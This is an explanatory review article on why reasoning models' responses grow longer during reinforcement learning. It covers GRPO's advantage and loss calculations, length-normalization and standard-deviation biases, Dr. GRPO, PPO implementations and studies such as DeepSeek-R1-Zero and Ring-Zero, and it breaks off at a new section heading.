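# Response Length Growth and Overthinking in Reasoning Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

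## How reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers produce such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The written working usually gets longer as training goes on. The extra length may well help on hard problems, but the finished models also reason at length about questions that need only a line or two, which researchers call overthinking. Overthinking makes the models slower and more expensive to use, and it sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers disagree about why the working gets longer, and much of the disagreement is about details of the training procedure.

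### Tokens, sampling and reward

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and researchers measure response length in tokens. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end marker or the text reaches a preset limit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, treated as a rule for choosing actions.

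The model samples a response one token at a time and can stop at any step before a preset limit, so the length is not fixed in advance. A small change in the probability of the end marker, or of a word like "wait" that starts a new line of thought, can therefore add or remove hundreds of tokens.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, can be very long. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, found that a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters used an average of 15,498 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics contest and got 30% of the problems right. On an easier set, where it got 84% right, it still averaged 5,483 tokens.

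Because the draws are random, the model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and its responses vary in correctness and length. A rollout is one complete response that the model produces during training. Liu and colleagues give each rollout a reward of 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Training on automatic checks of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) contrasts it with the older practice of training a second model to predict which responses people will prefer. RLVR suits mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with test suites. The check covers only the final answer, so a chain of thought can contain mistakes, detours or repeated verification without changing the score.

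### One step of GRPO

The debate centres on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At the start of each training step, the current model writes a group of rollouts for a question. Suppose it writes four. Two reach the correct answer, in 200 and 800 tokens, and two get it wrong, in 400 and 1,600 tokens. Each correct rollout receives a reward of 1 and each wrong one receives 0, so the mean reward is 0.5.

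GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the response did than expected. What counts as "expected" is simply the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Every reward in the example is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1.

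| Outcome | Length in tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Correct | 800 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong | 400 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

This calculation does not take length into account, so the 800-token response receives the same +1 as the 200-token response. GRPO also assigns a response's advantage to every token in it, since the final answer is the only evidence available. If 500 tokens of the 800-token response were a false start, they still receive +1. Correct algebra within the failed 1,600-token response receives −1.

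The size of the advantages depends on how many responses in the group are correct. If one of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect response gets about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of two open models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, filter such groups out of training for this reason.

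The update then adjusts the model's weights. It raises the probability of each token in the two correct responses, given the text that came before that token, and lowers the probability of each token in the two wrong ones. The quantity that training tries to maximize, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+S_2+\dots+S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

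$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over questions $q$ and the groups of responses to them.
- $S_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th response, an average over its tokens.
- $o_i$ is the $i$-th response in the group, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything in the response before that token.
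- $\pi_\theta$ is the model as it now stands, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy that wrote the responses.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the two. It equals 1 when the token is as likely as it was at the time of writing, and 1.1 when it has become 10% more likely.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far that ratio can usefully move before the clip function cuts it off.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

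The ratio is needed because training software generates responses in bulk and then makes several updates from them, so the model being updated soon differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. Clipping keeps any one token's probability from moving too far during these updates. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct response had a probability of 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 doesn't increase the objective any further. The drift term matters less than it once did. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04, but Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both drop the term.

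The remaining fraction, $1/|o_i|$, gives each response the same total weight in the sum, whatever its length. Researchers call this division length normalization. Training software usually minimizes a loss, which here is the same expression with its sign reversed, and a loss that contains this division is called a sample-level loss. One of the three explanations for growing responses depends on this division.

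GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate at each token how much reward the response will go on to earn. PPO's advantages can therefore differ between tokens in the same response.

### The length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The debate began with an observation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and Nature later published. In the paper's main experiment, DeepSeek trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general text-prediction model. The usual method at the time was to train a model to imitate worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped the imitation step because its researchers hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

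The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part rewarded correct results, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passed its tests. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. A short chain of thought could satisfy both parts as well as a long one. The researchers also limited the prompt's instructions to this structure so that they could observe the model's behavior without steering it.

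R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. For most of the run, a response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, compared with only 1,024 in the 2024 experiments in *DeepSeekMath*.

During training, the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers sampled several answers to each problem from the trained model and took the most common one, its score reached 86.7%, well above the average for human contestants. Over the same training steps, the average length of its responses grew steadily, and the model began generating hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem.

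At step 8,200 of the run, the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped, which they attribute to the new limit. Presumably some responses had been reaching the old limit, and a response cut off before its answer earns no accuracy reward. So the limit had been holding length down on at least some questions, even though the reward did not depend on length.

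DeepSeek's researchers described the growth in response length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation" and wrote that the model had learned, without anyone teaching it, to solve problems by thinking for longer. They linked the extra length to behaviours such as revisiting earlier steps and trying alternative solutions, and credited those behaviours with much of the gain in accuracy. They also reported an "aha moment" during training, when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections.

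The two curves do not by themselves show that longer reasoning improved accuracy. The accuracy figures are for AIME, while the length figures are for the training problems. A rise in both during a single run also has more than one possible explanation. Longer reasoning may have produced the better answers, or the model may have become better at mathematics while its responses grew for some unrelated reason. In the second case, much of the added text did not contribute to the improvement.

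Liu and colleagues cite several groups that reproduced the growth in response length with other algorithms and other code, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) documents it in the training of a trillion-parameter model. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), which deals with questions about sound recordings, response length under plain GRPO held steady for a while and then fell almost to zero, as the model learned to answer with no visible reasoning. With the paper's own richer reward, but without its length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. GRPO can evidently lengthen or shorten responses, depending on the task and the reward.

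### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three explanations for the growth, and more than one of them could be true of the same training run.

- **A learned ability.** On the view of DeepSeek's researchers, responses lengthen because checking and exploring lead to more correct answers, and training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers.
- **A side effect of the loss function.** Liu and colleagues argue that at least part of the growth comes from length normalization, which weakens the push against each token of a wrong response as that response gets longer.
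- **A habit that spreads.** Wu and colleagues argue that training on hard problems makes words such as "however" and "wait" more likely everywhere, because one set of weights handles every question, so that responses lengthen even on easy problems where every rollout is correct and every advantage is zero.

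## The view that longer reasoning is a learned ability

The case for a learned ability starts from the fact that language models do a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many dependent steps may need many tokens.

### Why some problems need many tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the number of sequential steps a model can carry out per token is the same for easy and hard questions. The model can carry out more steps by writing down an intermediate result and using it as input to another pass through the layers.

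When a model repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by 11 each time, each result depends on the one before it. Starting from 2, the results are 4, 5, 3, 9 and then 4 again. A model that has to answer at once must compute the whole chain in one pass through its layers, while a model that writes out each result needs to do only one squaring at a time. The model that writes out its results therefore needs roughly ten times as many tokens for a chain ten times as long.

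*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a formal version of this intuition by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that circuits of moderate size and fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Such circuits cannot, for example, tell whether a long string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. With T steps of chain of thought, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and other serial tasks, especially for models with few layers.

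The theorem describes what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. It does not establish whether reinforcement learning finds those weights or how many tokens a contest problem requires.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for the same pattern in three ordinary chat models that had no separate reasoning phase. Each model answered questions twice, once with room for little more than the answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for working. On two sets of mathematics problems, the working added between 54 and 68 percentage points. The largest model, for example, went from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. On two multiple-choice tests that depend mostly on recall, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. Accuracy without working also fell as problems required more dependent steps, while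 accuracy with working hardly changed. (The models may have seen some of the recall questions in training, as Kurtulush notes, so the small gains there are weaker evidence.)

These results show that some reasoning is much better than almost none on problems with several steps. They are weaker evidence about the lengths in dispute, since 2,048 tokens were enough for two of the three models to solve more than 90% of the GSM8K problems. The serial argument gives a good reason for the first few hundred tokens of working. Whether it also explains the next ten thousand depends on how many of the problem's steps rely on earlier ones, and it gives little reason for long responses to recall questions.

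### How training could favour longer responses

Even when a problem needs many tokens, a model learns to write them only if training rewards longer responses more often. GRPO can do this even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a hard problem include a check of the working, and 40% of those are correct, compared with 20% of the rest. The mean reward is 0.3, so rollouts with a check score 0.1 above the mean on average and the others score 0.1 below it. The update makes the tokens that begin a check more likely, and the added checks make responses longer.

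When short and long rollouts both always succeed on an easy problem, this pressure disappears. If learned ability fully explained the growth in response length, that growth should slow once extra text stops improving accuracy, and responses should lengthen little on questions the model already gets right.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism, and suggests that longer responses let a model explore more patterns of reasoning and develop better strategies. The paper reports training one vision-language model with the same algorithm on different data. Responses grew when the model trained on ViRL39k combined with a set of mathematics problems, but became much shorter when it trained on ViRL39k alone, so the data must have caused the difference. This result fits the ability view, but it also fits the explanation based on the loss function. In that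 explanation, wrong responses are the ones that lengthen, and different data change how often the model is wrong.

### What grows along with length

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a range of open base models, which have learned only to predict text, and found that length and accuracy rose together in most of them, as in R1-Zero. DeepSeek-Math-7B, one of the weaker models, more than tripled its performance in 80 training iterations while its responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. The paper also warns of unhealthy growth in unstable runs, where models repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. This raised the average length without any deeper reasoning, so a length curve alone can't show whether reasoning has improved.

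*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) provides more telling evidence. In this study, a model reasons about an optimization problem and then writes code for it, and the reward depends on what happens when a solver runs the code. The researchers supplied no examples of reasoning to imitate. As accuracy improved, the reasoning grew longer while the code stayed about the same length. Pressure to lengthen all text would presumably have lengthened the code too, so the growth seems to have occurred where deliberation could help. The researchers caution that length does not establish the quality of the reasoning.

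The predicted levelling-off also occurred in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trained models to write very long texts. The planning before the text grew for a while and then settled. The paper's explanation is that, past a certain point, more planning brings little benefit and uses up room that the text needs.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) comes closer to an experiment on response length, because its researchers changed the length limit partway through training. They started with a model that had already learned to reason by imitation and limited its responses to 8,000 tokens. The model had to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy fell at first, then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% before both levelled off.

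The model evidently made good use of the higher limit. Some of the gain may have come from letting it finish responses that the old limit had cut off before the answer, as with R1-Zero's jump when DeepSeek doubled its limit. In the first stage, though, the model regained its accuracy under a tight limit by learning to reason more compactly.

Supporters of the ability view also point to what the added text contains, such as backtracking from a failed attempt, verifying an answer and setting subgoals. They see these behaviours, which Gandhi and colleagues studied in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), as skills that naturally take up tokens. A model that abandons one approach and tries another will write more than a model that sticks with its first idea, and on a hard problem it will more often be right.

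### Ring-Zero and Olmo 3

The largest published test of this view is *Ring-Zero*, by researchers at Ant Group and several Chinese universities. They started from a base model with a trillion parameters and gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. The reward depended only on the correctness and format of the response. They limited responses to 4,000 tokens at first, doubled the limit every 800 steps until it reached 64,000, and moved to harder problems partway through. Average response length and reward rose together.

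After this first stage, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, averaged over 64 attempts. On AIME 2024 it scored 89.1%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. A sister model with 104 billion parameters went through the same kind of training and scored only 65.3% on AIME 2026.

The researchers also report that, without a specific reward for doing so, the trillion-parameter model divided its work into numbered steps, checked results by a second method and pursued several approaches in parallel. The smaller model had needed a hand-designed reward to structure and verify its work. If larger models pick up such habits more readily, that supports the view that the habits are useful skills discovered through training.

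Still, the run does not isolate the cause of the length growth, because the researchers also chose a token-level loss for this stage to encourage longer responses. Responses also lengthened on easy questions that the model already answered correctly, which the ability view does not predict. And the model did not need all of the text to reach its accuracy. The researchers next took the shortest correct responses, removed passages that the model itself judged redundant, and retrained the base model on the result. The retrained model wrote much more concisely and scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, almost four points higher than before.

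*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes reinforcement learning on a model that had already learned from long worked examples and from comparisons between better and worse responses. The response length of this seven-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3 Think, dipped slightly, rose slowly and then stabilized at a higher level. The researchers attribute the modest change to the earlier training, which had taught the model to write reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens.

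As responses grew longer over the reinforcement learning stage, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 45.0% on the OMEGA mathematics problems and from 62.7% to 64.6% on AIME 2025, but fell from 74.6% to 71.6% on AIME 2024. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so changes of two or three points mean little. Even so, a model that already reasons at length seems to gain much less from further growth in length than a base model does from its first few thousand tokens.

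The same project also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, including two early ones that differed in their midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected material. One was trained on too little reasoning data, and its response length stagnated during reinforcement learning, while the other's responses grew longer. The researchers infer from the flat length curve that the first model failed to use backtracking, answer verification and similar skills. Because that inference relies on length, the comparison can't also prove that length tracks those skills. The comparison does show that reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee longer responses, and that the model's earlier training data matters a great deal.

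### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If pretraining matters that much, reinforcement learning may not have created the habits that DeepSeek's researchers admired in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They gave it 500 mathematics problems and searched its responses for self-reflection, using both a list of phrases such as "double-check" and a second language model as a judge. They found a fair amount, including "Aha" and "wait". In one response, the model interrupted a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

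Earlier work, including *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* by Yeo and colleagues (2025), had suggested the same about the base models used in open replications of R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues extended the point to the original. They also noticed that different families of models favour different phrases, with Llama models often writing "think again" and Qwen models "check again", and they suspect that the pretraining data explain it. *Ring-Zero* offers a similar guess about its own model, which wrote "brain fart" when it caught an error and "nailed it" when pleased with a result. (Its researchers suspect internet forums.)

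Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflection helped the finished R1-Zero. They took questions on which it reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

This is evidence against treating every "wait" as a sign of better reasoning, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless. Comparing responses to the same question controls for the question's difficulty but not for differences between attempts. A model may well reflect more often when an attempt is already going wrong, just as people who visit a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. Liu and colleagues also leave open the possibility that reflection helps during training by leading the model to try solutions it otherwise wouldn't.

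The ability view more easily explains another of their measurements. On the same mathematics problems, R1-Zero's correct responses were about eight times as long as the base model's, and its incorrect responses had grown by about the same factor. Length normalization favours shorter correct responses, so it would not produce this pattern by itself. Part of the increase must come from harder problems that only R1-Zero could solve.

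### New ability or better use of an old one

Rare reflection in base models is expected on the ability view, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. A response must occur before it can earn a reward. On this view, training selects reflection where it helps, makes it more frequent and extends it over longer responses. R1-Zero does reflect more often than its base model. *Ring-Zero* applies this idea by deliberately amplifying reasoning tokens that have a very low probability at the start.

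The reply succeeds, I think most readers would agree, only for a weaker claim than DeepSeek's.

The model learned when and how much to check its work, but the text it was trained to predict already contained examples of checking.

The size of the improvement is also open to question. Liu and colleagues trained the small base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different prompt templates, the fixed wording placed around each question. Before training, it averaged 7.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with the R1-Zero template and 33.1% with no template. With suitable training questions, both versions reached about 40%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added about 32 points with the template and 7 without it. Much of the larger gain came from recovering ability that the unfamiliar template had suppressed.

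Researchers try to separate new ability from better use of old ability with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response has an independent probability p of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@1024 is already above 99.9%. Training that raises its pass@1 to 80% therefore barely changes its pass@1024. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model now does reliably what it could already do occasionally.

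Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a base model more likely to produce correct answers it could already reach. *SimpleRL-Zoo* concludes instead that the training is "not just reranking" the outputs a base model already produces. *Olmo 3* reports that pass@32 on AIME improved when its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and they take this as evidence that the model went beyond its initial capabilities. They had removed benchmark questions from the training data. Training with random rewards as a control produced no improvement, so the gains depended on rewarding correct answers.

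*Ring-Zero* proposes that each side is right about a different part of training. Early in its run, pass@1024 rose, which the researchers call discovery. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, which they call sharpening.

The word "discovery" may be too strong, because pass@1024 can rise when training only makes very rare successes more common. If p, the chance that one sample is correct, rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 64%, although the model could already produce the solution. *Ring-Zero* seems to accept this reading, since it describes the discovered patterns as dormant in the base model and states that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the knowledge acquired in pretraining.

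A model that learns to use a rare skill reliably has become more capable in practice, and it may need longer responses to do so. But pass@k counts a correct answer the same whether it took 500 tokens or 50,000, so settling the dispute between discovery and sharpening would not show how much of the added text the improvement needed.

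## The view that the loss function makes wrong answers longer

Responses could also grow during training even if the extra text doesn't help. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's loss itself causes some of the growth, mainly in wrong answers, because it divides each response's contribution by its length. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how much the model learns from easy and hard questions.

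### Dividing by response length

Length normalization makes the push on each token equal to the response's advantage divided by its length. The pushes for the four example responses are as follows:

| Outcome | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Correct | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | −1 | −0.000625 |

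Per token, the loss encourages the short correct response most and discourages the long wrong response least. It discourages each token of the 400-token wrong response four times as strongly as each token of the 1,600-token one, only because the shorter response is a quarter as long.

This could lengthen wrong answers. Suppose the two wrong responses differ from the first token onwards, and the model is equally likely to begin either one. If both first tokens were pushed down equally, the odds between them would stay even. But GRPO pushes down the first token of the short response more, so the model becomes relatively more likely to begin the long one. Over many updates, its wrong answers get longer. By the same logic, its correct answers should get shorter, because GRPO reinforces the first token of the short correct response more strongly.

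The net effect on average length therefore depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* predicts longer responses at low accuracy and shorter ones at high accuracy. It also describes the effect under GRPO as fairly small, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports a bias towards shorter outputs in a vision model trained to find the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing the loss by response length pushed the model towards reporting too few objects.

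In mathematics, wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, but that alone is weak evidence for the bias. Liu and colleagues point out that hard questions call for more reasoning and also produce more mistakes. Comparing loss functions on the same questions is more informative. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several training methods on the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. GRPO was one of two methods under which wrong responses were much longer than correct ones.

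### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation of a group's rewards is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and falls towards zero as the group approaches all correct or all wrong. Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

The exact size of the effect comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If $k$ of a group's $G$ responses are correct, the update for that question is

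$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The term $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change to the weights that would make the correct responses more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma$. (The formula leaves response length aside.)

With eight responses, $\sigma$ is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. Other things being equal, the update on a question with one correct response is 66% as large as the update on an evenly split question under GRPO, and 44% as large without dividing by $\sigma$. The evenly split question has the larger effect in both cases, so GRPO overweights very easy and very hard questions only relative to the exact gradient.

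Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, extreme problems would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% without the division. With groups of eight, the shares would be much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because many groups on extreme problems are all correct or all wrong and contribute nothing to the update.

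The extra weight may even be useful. The figures for groups of eight come from a simulation that represented each of 6,000 questions as a single adjustable probability of success. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start was 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation didn't include a language model, so it can't show how the division affects response length.

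### The exact gradient and Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues call these effects biases because neither division appears when one works out the training update from the goal of training, which is to maximize the expected reward. For a question $q$, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses $o$, of each response's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)$$

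The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises this sum fastest. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, it equals

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

The second step holds because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This sum is not divided by the number of tokens.

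Subtracting a baseline $B$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that $B$ does not depend on the token being chosen. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the extra term is

$$\sum_{o_t}\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\,B=B\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{o_t}\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})=B\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward as a baseline to make the gradient estimate less noisy. That mean includes the response's own reward, but this only scales the whole update by $(G-1)/G$, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

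Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the goal, because it multiplies each question's gradient by a different number. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a question, the exact gradient raises the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick explain that with very large groups, GRPO instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steepest where $p$ is near 0 or 1.

Liu and colleagues propose dropping both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean reward. Their code divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's own length. In the running example, every token in a correct response gets +0.5 and every token in a wrong response gets −0.5, all divided by the same constant. The 1,600-token response now has eight times the total weight of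 the 200-token one. This follows from the exact gradient, since a longer response contains more choices to adjust.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes updates noisier because Dr. GRPO's gradients have higher variance. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that a distortion related to difficulty also remains, with or without division by the standard deviation, because only groups with mixed results train the model. For example, if the model solves a question 5% of the time, a correct response should get an advantage of 0.95. But any group of eight that contains a correct response has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so the advantage, before any rescaling, is at most 0.875.

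### Training with each loss

Liu and colleagues compared the two losses by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. During training they tested the models on AIME 2024 and four other mathematics benchmarks.

Under both losses, responses got longer as the reward rose, as they had in R1-Zero. After the improvement in reward slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but grew much less under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave substantially shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks, as the theory predicts, and Liu and colleagues report that its reasoning performance did not decline.

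This is good evidence that the form of the loss affects length, since the model, the questions and the reward were the same in both runs. But Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from each.

The team also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a mathematically weak base model from another family. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised its average benchmark score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the researchers pretrained the model further on mathematical text, including questions joined to their answers, the same training raised the score to 20.7%. When they compared the two losses on Llama, accuracy and response length again rose together under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented the rise in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run might well have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length.

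Training without the divisions still produced a strong result. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. They limited each response in the test to 3,000 tokens.

### The same division in PPO software

Several groups had seen responses lengthen under PPO, whose formula adds up the contributions of a response's tokens without dividing by its length. This looks like a serious problem for an explanation based on dividing by length.

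Liu and colleagues therefore examined the code of five open-source implementations of PPO for language models: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divide the loss by response length, which the PPO formula does not do. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero are attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, so the growth observed in those projects can't be used as evidence that responses grow without this division.

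The mismatch is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over tokens is harmless there because it divides every block's loss by the same number. In reinforcement learning, response lengths differ, so the same averaging introduces a bias.

### Negative rewards in PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) appeared a month after the paper by Liu and colleagues. It makes a separate argument, about PPO, and also concludes that wrong answers make responses grow longer.

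PPO's second model predicts, at each point in a response, how much reward the response will earn. Call that prediction $V$. The surprise at a token, $\delta_t$, is any reward received there plus the change in the prediction. It is usually small, because the reward arrives only at the end. At the last token it equals the final reward minus the last prediction, a quantity that Fatemi and colleagues call $R$. PPO's advantage adds up the surprises from a token onwards, shrinking each by a factor $\lambda$ for every token of distance:

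$$\hat{A}_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

With the common setting $\lambda=0.95$, the final surprise counts in full for the last token, at 95% for the one before it, and at less than 1% for a token 100 places earlier. Added up over a long response, these shares come to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20, whether the response has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. PPO software then averages over the $T$ tokens of the response, and the loss is the negative of that average:

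$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

If $R$ is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Training minimizes the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that a negative reward favours longer responses. If $R$ is +1, the losses are −0.02 and −0.002, so the shorter response has the lower loss. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the main term of the loss is −$R$ at any length and this effect disappears, but training becomes slower and less stable.

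The theorem's approximation leaves out an error of up to roughly $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next. This bound does not shrink as responses get longer. For a response of 10,000 tokens with $R=-0.5$, it exceeds the main term unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.00005. The actual errors may partly cancel, but the theorem guarantees little at the lengths that reasoning models reach. It also compares values of the loss at different lengths, but training follows the gradient with respect to token probabilities, which those values do not determine.

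The $T$ in the denominator comes from averaging over tokens, which is the division that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO codebases. If the software summed the tokens' contributions, as PPO's formula prescribes, the main term would be $-R/(1-\lambda)$, which does not depend on length. This argument is therefore not fully independent of theirs.

### Training on problems the model never solves

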